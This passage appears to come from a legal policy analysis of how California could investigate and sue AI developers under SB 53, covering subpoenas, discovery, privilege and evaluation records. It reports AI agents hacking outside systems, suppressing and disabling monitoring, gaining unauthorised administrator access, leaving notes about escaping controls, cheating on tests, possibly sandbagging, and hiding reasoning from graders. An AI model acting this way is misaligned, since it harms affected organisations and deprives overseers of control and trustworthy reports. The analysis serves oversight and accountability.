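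Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic itself disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

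OpenAI also disclosed the attack on Hugging Face voluntarily, but California claims to have obtained a much higher incident count from the company than the public had seen. Anthropic's own count of four leaves out a separate case that UK government testers reported. Outsiders cannot tell from this count whether Anthropic had fewer incidents than OpenAI, searched less thoroughly or used a narrower definition.

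The disclosures still give an investigator a place to start, because Anthropic admitted a misconfiguration, which partly establishes what was in place during the tests. The state would then need to show that the misconfiguration broke a promise in Anthropic's statutory framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework. An accidental connection could break a promise to keep test systems offline, but not a promise to review their security every year.

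Regulators should be careful about treating disclosures as a measure of misconduct. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers might have had them too. Meta soon disclosed incidents of its own. If prosecutors pursue only the companies that report most openly, other developers will have a reason to investigate less or publish less.

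### A company's own reports as evidence

The state could use OpenAI's incident report against the company in court, because a document a company publishes under its own name clearly falls within the hearsay exception for a party's own statements. OpenAI could not usually rely on the same exception to prove its version of events. To prove that it had validated the sandbox, for example, it would need a witness or another admissible record.

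The value of an admission depends on its wording. OpenAI's statement that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" establishes a fact about the safeguards. Its statement that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" sounds more damaging but is less precise. OpenAI did not identify the signals, say who should have responded or admit that the framework required a response. It could argue that it was judging itself with hindsight, as it said in the report.

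OpenAI could later correct an admission in a published report or offer evidence that it was wrong, although a court might ask why the company had published it after an extensive investigation with outside advisers. A formal admission in court papers is harder to contest because it normally settles the fact for that case.

Developers' incident reports also list improvements made after an accident. OpenAI, for example, now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code generally bars the use of later precautions to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The state might still use the new monitoring requirement for another purpose, such as showing that monitoring was feasible if OpenAI denied it. Section 1151 also does not exclude OpenAI's description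 of its earlier safeguards merely because it appears in the same report.

The count of 80 could also be an admission if OpenAI gave it to the Attorney General in a written answer. The state should then quote the answer in full, including any definition or qualification. If OpenAI wrote that it had identified "more than 80 events for review", the complaint's phrase "lost control" would overstate the admission.

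## Obtaining the developer's internal records

The state usually needs unpublished documents to find out whether the developer ran a promised test or who approved a release. California's Attorney General can force a company to produce these documents by investigative subpoena before filing a lawsuit and through discovery afterwards.

### Before a lawsuit: investigative subpoenas

*Government Code section 11180* lets the head of each state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General, who heads the California Department of Justice, can use this power to investigate suspected breaches of the laws the office enforces, including SB 53. Under *Government Code section 11181*, the office can subpoena documents and testimony, send written questions, and hear complaints. A private watchdog such as the Midas Project cannot issue these subpoenas itself, but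 it can complain to the office.

The state does not need evidence of a violation to begin an investigation. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that the Attorney General, who was investigating the concrete-block industry, could demand about 15 months of documents from a manufacturer without filing charges. The court compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it.

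Those limits are easy to meet if the state knows which records it wants. A court would almost certainly accept a demand for the plans, outputs and scores of every biological-weapons evaluation of a model released on 10 March, but it might well find a demand for "all documents about safety", which could cover much of an AI developer's email, too indefinite.

A company that wants to resist a subpoena must state its objection. Under *Government Code section 11187*, the Attorney General then has to petition the superior court, and a judge can rule on the objection only in that proceeding. The company can't go to court first to have the subpoena cancelled, but it has little need to, because it can object and wait. If the court orders production and the company still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. In Rocklite's case, the trial court imposed a $500 fine and ordered the company's officers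 to jail until it produced the documents.

The California Supreme Court annulled the contempt order against Rocklite because the state had given its papers to a sales manager and an office manager without the legally required notice that they were receiving them on the company's behalf. *Government Code section 11184* now expressly requires the state to serve these subpoenas in the same way as a summons.

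Partial compliance may be harder to deal with than open refusal. The state must assert in its petition that the company "failed and refused" to produce what the subpoena required. A company that hands over some documents and says it is still searching has not clearly refused, so the state has to work out what is missing before it can ask a judge to order the company to produce it. This is another reason to ask for specific records.

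California's Attorney General may share what the office obtains with prosecutors in other states who are responsible for investigating the same conduct, if they agree to keep it confidential. Once New York's RAISE Act is in force, documents that California obtains about a model could also support a case in New York.

### After filing: discovery

Once the state has sued, California's Civil Discovery Act lets it, like any party, request anything relevant to the subject of the case that is admissible or reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. The state can therefore request a junior engineer's message that "we skipped bio", even if the hearsay rule later keeps it out of the trial. The company normally has 30 days to answer a written request, and the judge can penalise it for refusing without good reason.

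The state can get the records themselves through document requests. Written questions, called interrogatories, are better for facts that the state would otherwise have to piece together, such as the date of every evaluation and the model version tested. The state can also ask the company to admit a fact. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the state could ask OpenAI to admit that it had no Safeguards Report on misalignment on 5 February 2026. If OpenAI denied this without good grounds and the state later proved it, the court could make OpenAI pay the cost of proving it.

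The deposition of a company representative is the most useful tool for proving that something did not happen. The state lists the topics, such as all biological-weapons testing of the model before 10 March, and the company must send the people most qualified to testify about them. They have to answer from what the company knows or can reasonably find out, not only from their own memories. An engineer can testify only that she did not run the test, but if a representative testifies that the company searched, found no record of the test and knows of nobody who ran it, that comes much closer to proving that nobody did. The testimony should also avoid the hearsay problem, because the company chose the witness to speak for it. The company could still produce a contrary record later, but it would have to explain why its representative had missed it.

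The state can also subpoena records held by outsiders, including laboratories that test models for developers and organisations affected by a model's behaviour. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of "misaligned activity" by 30 September 2026. If OpenAI gives the state a redacted copy of a message to one of these organisations, the recipient should have the full text.

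The developer can also use discovery to demand the state's documents, question its witnesses and learn their identities, which may deter an employee who would have helped on condition of anonymity. The state may be able to keep using its investigative power alongside discovery, since section 11181 covers any "investigation or action", but a developer could object that the court's discovery rules should govern a pending case.

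### What to ask for

Each request for records should be tied to a particular kind of departure from the framework. The table uses the example of the invented developer that promised a biological-weapons evaluation and released its model on 10 March.

| Request | Departure it could reveal | Why ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation plans and raw results | Test not run, or run late | The plan lists what staff intended to run; raw outputs usually carry dates and are harder to invent afterwards than a summary score |
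| Model version history | Test not run, or run late | A test on a January version may not satisfy a promise to test the version that customers received in March |
| Safeguard tests and settings | Threshold crossed without the promised safeguard | A filter can exist and still be switched off, or cover only some users |
| Approval minutes and the papers behind them | Approval by the wrong person or body | They should identify who decided, when, and what evidence they had |
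| Drafts of the system card, with comments | Promised finding not published | A finding in a draft that is missing from the final card shows that staff knew of it |
| Messages about deadlines | Any, especially a skipped or late test | They may explain why staff missed a step, which bears on the size of the penalty, and they identify witnesses |
| Internal versions of the framework and messages about what its clauses mean | Any | They help to establish which text applied and how staff understood it before the dispute |

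The wording of a document request matters most when the state is trying to prove an omission. A request for documents showing that nobody ran the biological-weapons test will probably produce nothing, because people rarely write such documents. The state should instead request documents sufficient to identify every evaluation of the model between 1 January and 10 March, which should produce a list it can check for the test. It should also ask for files in their original format, since a printout of a results table may omit the table's creation date.

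For GPT-5.3-Codex, three narrow requests would cover most of what the public record leaves open. The first is for any Safeguards Report on misalignment, including drafts. The second is for records of how many employees used the model and for what, because the clause applies only to large-scale internal deployment. The third is for messages written before the release about whether the clause depended on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's explanation would look much more credible than it does now if its staff had read the clause that way since 2025, but it would look like an excuse if they first mentioned autonomy after the model had crossed the cybersecurity thresholds.

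### What lawyers can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to obtain or give legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, which the state can still prove in other ways. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), after a drug company's lawyers had questioned employees about payments to foreign officials. The government could not see the employees' answers to the lawyers, but it could question the same employees itself.

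Suppose an engineer writes to the developer's general counsel on 9 March: "We haven't run the biological test and we launch tomorrow. Is that a problem?" The developer can withhold her message. But if the state asks her under oath whether she had run the test by 9 March, she has to answer, even though she told the lawyer the same thing. If she attached the evaluation schedule to her message, the state can still get it from the system where her team keeps it. Otherwise, a company could hide any fact by sending it to its legal department.

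California strongly protects the communication itself. In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), the retailer had asked a law firm whether some of its managers were exempt from overtime pay. The California Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the firm's whole letter, including its factual passages, and that the trial court should not have ordered a review of it to separate the facts from the advice. An investigator will therefore usually do better to look for the original records than to fight over a lawyer's memo. The privilege does not normally hide whether or when a conversation took place, or who took part, so the state could still learn that the engineer contacted the general counsel the day before the launch.

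Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged. Minutes of a safety committee are ordinary business records even if a lawyer attended, although the company can redact any passage in which the lawyer gave legal advice. The boundary is harder to draw where lawyers help carry out the framework. OpenAI's legal department, for example, oversees the publication of changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. Its advice on whether a change is "material" under SB 53 would probably be privileged, but a message about when to upload the new version probably would not.

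A separate protection, called work product, covers what lawyers prepare for their clients. In California, the state can never obtain a lawyer's written impressions, opinions or legal research, and can obtain other work product only if going without it would unfairly prejudice the state's case. This matters most after an accident, when lawyers often run the internal investigation. The state may be unable to obtain their notes on interviews with engineers, but it can question the engineers and demand the logs that the lawyers read. A safety evaluation that the framework requires before every release is unlikely to become work product merely because the legal department ordered it, since the company had to run it anyway.

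A company can lose these protections by relying on the protected material in its defence. If a developer argued that a false statement was reasonable because its lawyers had approved it, the state could ask to see their advice. OpenAI avoided this in February by relying on internal experts rather than lawyers to support its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. But the experts' technical assessment is probably not privileged, so the state could ask for it.

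In discovery, a company that withholds documents as privileged must give the other side enough information to assess the claim, usually in a list of each document's date, author and recipients. Even without the documents, the state can use this list to identify people to question, such as engineers who exchanged forty documents with lawyers in the week before a release.

### Trade secrets and security

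AI developers have good reasons to keep some records secret. A competitor could copy a training method, and an attacker could use a list of requests that a filter fails to block. California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would help conceal fraud or otherwise be unjust. In *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre failure wanted the manufacturer's rubber formulas. The California Court of Appeal required them to show that they needed the formulas to prove their case, and found that they had not.

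The state should be able to meet that standard for most of what it needs. To prove that a safety test was late, it needs the date of the test and the version tested, neither of which is likely to be very secret. It will seldom need the model's weights or training data. A dispute over whether a safeguard was strong enough is harder, because the state may need sensitive details of the safeguard as evidence. Courts often handle this with a protective order, which might let only the lawyers and named experts see the documents, or require the experts to read them on a computer at the company's offices.

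In December 2025, xAI made a broader trade-secret argument when it sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In a commentary for LawAI, Sokhansanj explains xAI's argument that the law takes its property and forces it to speak, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. Even if xAI is right, its argument applies less well to subpoenas, because a trade secret loses its value when it is published but not when an investigator obtains it under a duty of confidentiality.

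SB 53 lets developers redact published documents for security reasons, but that permission does not mention subpoenas. The act also requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state can request it. A request can still allow redactions where full disclosure would be dangerous. For example, if the state only needs to know whether a biological-weapons test took place, the developer can black out the questions and answers and leave the dates, model version and scores.

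### California v. OpenAI

Other states had approached OpenAI before California sued. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed the company on 12 June 2026 for documents on a wide range of subjects, including advertising, health data, minors and company policies. That consumer-protection inquiry began a month before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the hack. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that their demand covered any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. A demand to preserve records does not require a company to hand them over, but it makes a later loss of records much harder to excuse.

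#### From subpoena to complaint

California announced a formal investigation of the hack in September and served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta said at the time that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models should be legally accountable, and that his office was trying to determine "if that is the case here" (quoted in Duball's report).

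Forty-seven days later, on 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, he is seeking orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, plus civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of any profits from those practices.

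The California Attorney General makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that the state believes them but does not claim direct knowledge. Beyond its claims about Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

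Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Since a framework under SB 53 must cover this risk, documents about those agents could reveal a departure from the framework, whichever laws the state relies on in this lawsuit.

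#### The alleged breach of internal policies

The state alleges in half a sentence of the complaint's introduction that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state does not identify a policy there, or say who broke it and when. To prove the allegation, it would have to take the same steps as in a framework case.

The state says it has little material for this because OpenAI gave it only public information and redacted copies of messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's conclusion that "far more is required". If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI produced none of the internal records in the request list above. The allegation about internal policies would then have to rest on other sources, such as employees or OpenAI's published reports, or on inference from the incidents.

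A court would want to see the subpoenas before accepting that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew of. If the subpoenas called for a list of every incident, OpenAI withheld something the state had clearly requested. OpenAI may have objected that the requests were too broad, or it may have been producing documents in stages, which is common in large investigations. Forty-seven days is a short time to search the records of a company that size, although OpenAI could have handed over a policy manual in that time.

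OpenAI disputed that it had been secretive. In statements quoted by Boone and by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, it pointed to its detailed technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. OpenAI did not specify in these statements which documents it gave the state. Both sides could be right, because a company can publish a great deal about an accident and still withhold the logs and messages needed to check its account.

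The state could have asked a court to enforce its subpoenas under section 11187. Whether or not it did, it can now also use discovery in its lawsuit. Because it has put OpenAI's policies and public assurances in dispute, it can request the policies, monitoring logs and drafts of the assurances, and question a company representative about them. If those records showed a breach of the published framework, the Attorney General could ask to add a claim under SB 53 or could bring a separate case.

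Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no court had ruled on the accusations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days from service to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not yet due.

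### Records from private lawsuits

Private parties who sue developers on grounds other than SB 53 can use the same discovery tools. Trial exhibits and testimony usually become public, and an Attorney General can use them as leads.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders over its move away from its original charitable structure, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of critics cited the trial evidence to claim that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance structure by what they stood to gain personally, that the trial record indicated a lack of accounting for the nonprofit's assets, and that text messages between Sam Altman and two Microsoft executives raised doubts about the board's independence. The coalition therefore asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to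 revisit the agreement under which his office had allowed OpenAI's restructuring.

These claims all concern money and control. None identifies a skipped safety test, a missing safeguard or an improper approval, so they do not help to prove a departure, although a board that lacks independence may be worse at enforcing a framework. The text messages are a useful example of how senior people often settle things, so a request for "messages about deadlines" should cover phones and chat applications as well as company email.

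### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has a more direct route to some of the same records. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation that the Act makes it keep, along with any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If what the Commission receives is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, including through access to the source code.

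The penalties are much heavier than California's. A provider that ignores a request, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, so by early December it had held this power for about four months.

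California cannot count on receiving files from the EU's AI Office, because the office checks compliance only with EU law and must protect confidential information. But California can subpoena the developer's copies of what it sent to the office. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise to give the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. If a developer told the office that it had finished a test on a model in February but left that test out of the model's system card, the state could ask about the discrepancy.

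## Reading evaluation records and decision logs

Once the state has a developer's files, it has to arrange them in the order the events should have happened. A release under a typical framework produces eight records, from the test plan to the record of when customers received the model. A record that is missing or dated out of order points to a particular kind of departure from the framework.

### The chain of records behind a release

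| Record | What a complete one holds | What a gap or wrong date could show |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Tasks, scoring rule, number of attempts, pass mark, author, date | No plan: perhaps nobody intended to run the test. A plan written after the run: staff may have fitted the rules to the result |
| Model version | An identifier for the exact weights, plus the instructions, tools and filters around them | The developer tested one model and released another |
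| Test run | Start and end times, settings, full transcripts, errors and refusals | Test not run, or run after release |
| Score | Result for each task, the calculation, every repeat run | The developer published a favourable run and left out others |
| Finding on the threshold | Who decided, on what evidence, any dissent, date | Nobody decided whether the model had crossed, or they decided after release |
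| Safeguard test | Version of the safeguard, which traffic it covered, attacks tried, failures, date | Threshold crossed without the promised safeguard, or with one tested too late |
| Approval | Name of the person or body, papers they saw, conditions, time | Approval by the wrong person, or before the results arrived |
| Deployment | Time, model version, which customers, safeguard settings on the day | The developer ignored a condition of the approval, or left a safeguard off |

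It usually helps to read the records backwards, starting from the deployment record. An investigator then knows exactly which version customers received, and can ask who approved it, what safeguard results they saw, and which run produced the score they relied on. Records traced forward from the test plan may be complete and orderly but lead to a model that the developer never released.

A difference of a few hours between records can matter. If a committee approved a release at 10 a.m. and the test results reached the company's database at 4 p.m., the committee may have approved the model without seeing the results. But a researcher may have shown the committee an early summary, so the state also needs the committee's papers. A gap in the records may also have an explanation, such as a team keeping its results in another system. A missing step is a departure only if the developer committed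 to that step in its framework.

### A score just below the threshold

Even a complete record may not show whether a model crossed a threshold. In another invented case, a developer promises in its framework that once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, it will test a safeguard before release. The safeguard is a filter that blocks attacks on real systems. In early March the model attempts 100 tasks and solves 46.

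If the 100 tasks are a sample of the hacking problems the developer cares about, the score is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. The standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either side of the score. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate formula, gives a range from about 37% to 56%, which includes the threshold.

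The score therefore does not show whether the model is above or below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 46 or lower about 24% of the time. For someone who began with no opinion about the true rate, a score of 46 leaves about a 21% chance that the rate is above 50%. The state has to show that a crossing is more likely than not, so it would lose on this evidence. But a safety team would be reckless to treat a model as proven safe when there is a one-in-five chance that it is dangerous. To rule out 50% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 600 tasks, assuming the model kept solving 46% of them.

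All this depends on the wording of the promise. If the framework applies when a model "solves at least 50 of the 100 tasks in our standard test", the developer can say that a score of 46 is below 50 and that the interval is irrelevant. If it applies when a model "is capable of solving half of such tasks", the test is the model's underlying ability. A developer can avoid the argument by treating an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

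### What experts would dispute

Each side would probably call an expert on the test itself, but the experts would have few agreed standards to appeal to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which first set out SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, noted that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science.

#### The tested version

Developers often test a snapshot of a model during training, so the released version may be more capable. If the test in the invented case used a snapshot from January, the developer might say that later training only changed the model's tone. Training records from the weeks in between would help to check that claim, as would rerunning some of the tasks on both versions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reports that the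 length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate describes progress from one model to the next, not within the training of a single model, but it is a reason to distrust a two-month-old score.

The expert also has to know whether a record describes a capability test or a safeguard test. A developer should switch the filters off when measuring what a model can do, because a refusal hides the model's ability. Anthropic calls this standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations. Having the filters off is a serious defect in a safeguard test, which has to use the filters that customers will get.

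#### The model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do. It includes prompting the model to write out a chain of thought and counting the best of several attempts (best-of-N). A model given one quick attempt at each task may score far below what a patient attacker could get from it.

The transcripts of the failures are the best evidence on this point. Suppose the state's expert reads all 54 in the invented case and finds that eight happened because a software tool crashed. Without those tasks, the model solved 46 of 92, or exactly 50%. The developer's expert then reads the successes and finds three in which the model cheated by locating the answer file. Without those as well, it solved 43 of 89, or about 48%. Both corrections are reasonable, and each expert should make both, including the one that hurts their side. If the developer still has the tested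 version, a rerun with a working tool and no answer file would be more convincing than either calculation.

A model may also hold back deliberately. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also caught many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. In a lawsuit, the state could put similar questions to OpenAI under oath. The problem remains, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its case that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

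#### Changes after the results

A test plan is most useful as evidence if staff wrote it before they saw any results. Otherwise they can drop awkward tasks, cut the number of attempts or choose among several runs. Choosing among runs can have a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the developer tests it on five separate sets of 100 tasks, there is about a 75% chance that at least one score will be 46 or lower. A system card that reports only that score would be misleading about the model, even though the score is accurate for that run, so a complete record includes every repeat.

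A developer can also change the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so in a revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 26 May 2026. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people who might build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August Risk Report, the company said its models might give such people significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it revised the threshold to more closely track the danger it is concerned about.

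A revision like this isn't a departure in itself, since SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish and justify the change. An investigator would want to know when the company got its test results, approved the new wording, published it and released the model. If the results came first, messages between the people who drafted the revision may show whether they were correcting a bad definition or avoiding a duty.

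#### Thresholds that rest on judgment

For some thresholds, no score can settle whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one such threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's then-current threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it clarified that the doubling refers to the combined progress of AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers. Someone applying these two readings to the same data could reach different answers.

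The records from the second half of 2026 show how much can depend on which document an investigator sees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its indicators.

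METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company said in the filing that it based this decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

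To prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, someone would need to know how the company applied its own definition then and whether it used the same method in November. The decision log should record both. Even if the crossing were proved, the consequences might be slight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets it describes as "ambitious but achievable". A court would find it hard to determine when a company had failed to pursue a goal.

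### What a decision log adds to the score

The invented developer's promise is much firmer. Its log entry for 10 March records that the safety team declared the threshold met. The company released the model on 20 March. The only safeguard test in its files is dated 25 March, five days after the release.

The team may have made its declaration because the interval included 50%, or because someone noticed the crashed tool. If the framework leaves the decision to the safety team, the reason hardly matters, because the declaration triggers the duty. If the trigger is the model's actual ability, the entry is still strong evidence, since it records what the people closest to the results concluded before there was any dispute. A court can also admit the entry against the company as the company's own statement if the team had authority to speak for the company on the subject.

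The table compares this evidence with two weaker cases. In one, the state has only public documents: a dated copy of the framework, the release announcement, and a system card with the score of 46 and a statement that the developer tests its safeguards. In the other, the state has only an engineer who says that the safety team "had called it" before launch and that she herself tested the filter afterwards.

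| What the state must prove | Public record only | Engineer's account only | Public record plus internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 covers the developer and the model | Probably, if the developer published the document as its SB 53 framework | No, unless she knows the revenue and computing power | Yes, with accounts and training records |
| This text was in force | Yes, barring an unpublished revision | No; she may remember the rule but not its wording | Yes |
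| The text required a tested safeguard before release | Yes | No | Yes |
| The trigger occurred | No; a score of 46 leaves it open | Partly, if she was present for the decision | Yes, from the entry of 10 March |
| The developer did not test the safeguard before release | No; the card gives no test date | Partly; someone else may have tested it | Yes, unless an earlier test turns up |

The developer could still dispute the last two rows. It might say that the declaration was only a precaution, but this is a weak answer, because a company that decides to treat a model as dangerous has little excuse for omitting what its framework requires for dangerous models. It might also say that the test took place on 18 March and that 25 March is only the date of the written report. The raw outputs should show when the test was run. If the developer claims there was an earlier test, it will have to produce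 the record, since the state now has enough evidence to expect an answer.

Proof that the filter worked perfectly from the first day could reduce the penalty, but it would not be a defence, because the developer promised to test the filter before release. The approval record could increase the penalty if the executive who signed on 20 March knew that the test was still five days away. An investigator should also check whether the framework allows executives to waive the test, because a valid waiver would be a complete defence.

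### Anthropic's lapses under its own policy

Developers rarely publish a comparison of their own records with their own promises. Anthropic did so in October 2024, a year after it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy and more than a year before SB 53 took effect. In Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and a longer note on its policy page, the company listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

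- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required a formal amendment.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the evaluations to establish a safety buffer. The policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model could not pass a threshold unnoticed between tests.

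Finding each lapse took different evidence. Anthropic says its internal Capability Report had disclosed the weak elicitation. A reviewer could find the delay only by comparing completion dates with the interval in the policy, and the substituted tasks only by comparing the tests with the policy's text. To notice the missing buffer, a reviewer would have to know what the evaluations could and could not predict. Outsiders could have made few of these checks.

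Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It said the extra three days had improved the evaluations and the new autonomy tasks were a better measure than the old ones. Those explanations are plausible, but the company was judging itself. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, so the same three-day delay would not have broken the new rule.

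The policy has changed a great deal since. Version 3.0, of February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and includes procedures for redacting these reports and for outside review. Employees can report suspected violations or ask about them informally. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not yet done so.

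#### The contractor platforms

The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a much larger failure than those of 2024. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors used screening that could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic plans for.

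The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. An investigator who searched the safety logs for blocked or suspicious requests would have found none from these platforms, and might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well. Only the raw transcripts could show what the contractors had asked. A record of a safeguard test should therefore list the traffic the safeguard covers.

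To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is somewhat reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends heavily on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag.

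Anthropic then corrected a finding in its February Risk Report, where it had called the risk from its models very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the February risk as low. It also said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

SB 53 applied for the last few months of the gap, from January to April 2026. To prove a departure under the law, the state would need a promise in the Frontier Compliance Framework that covered contractors' use of the models, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, as Anthropic confirms. The February rating could support a separate claim about a false statement, but if nobody at Anthropic knew of the gap when it published the report, the company could argue that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Dated messages about the software flag could help show whether anyone knew by then.

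The same report covers other failures. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' chains of thought to grading. A model graded on its written reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes a clean transcript weaker evidence of safe behavior.

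#### A search that missed an incident

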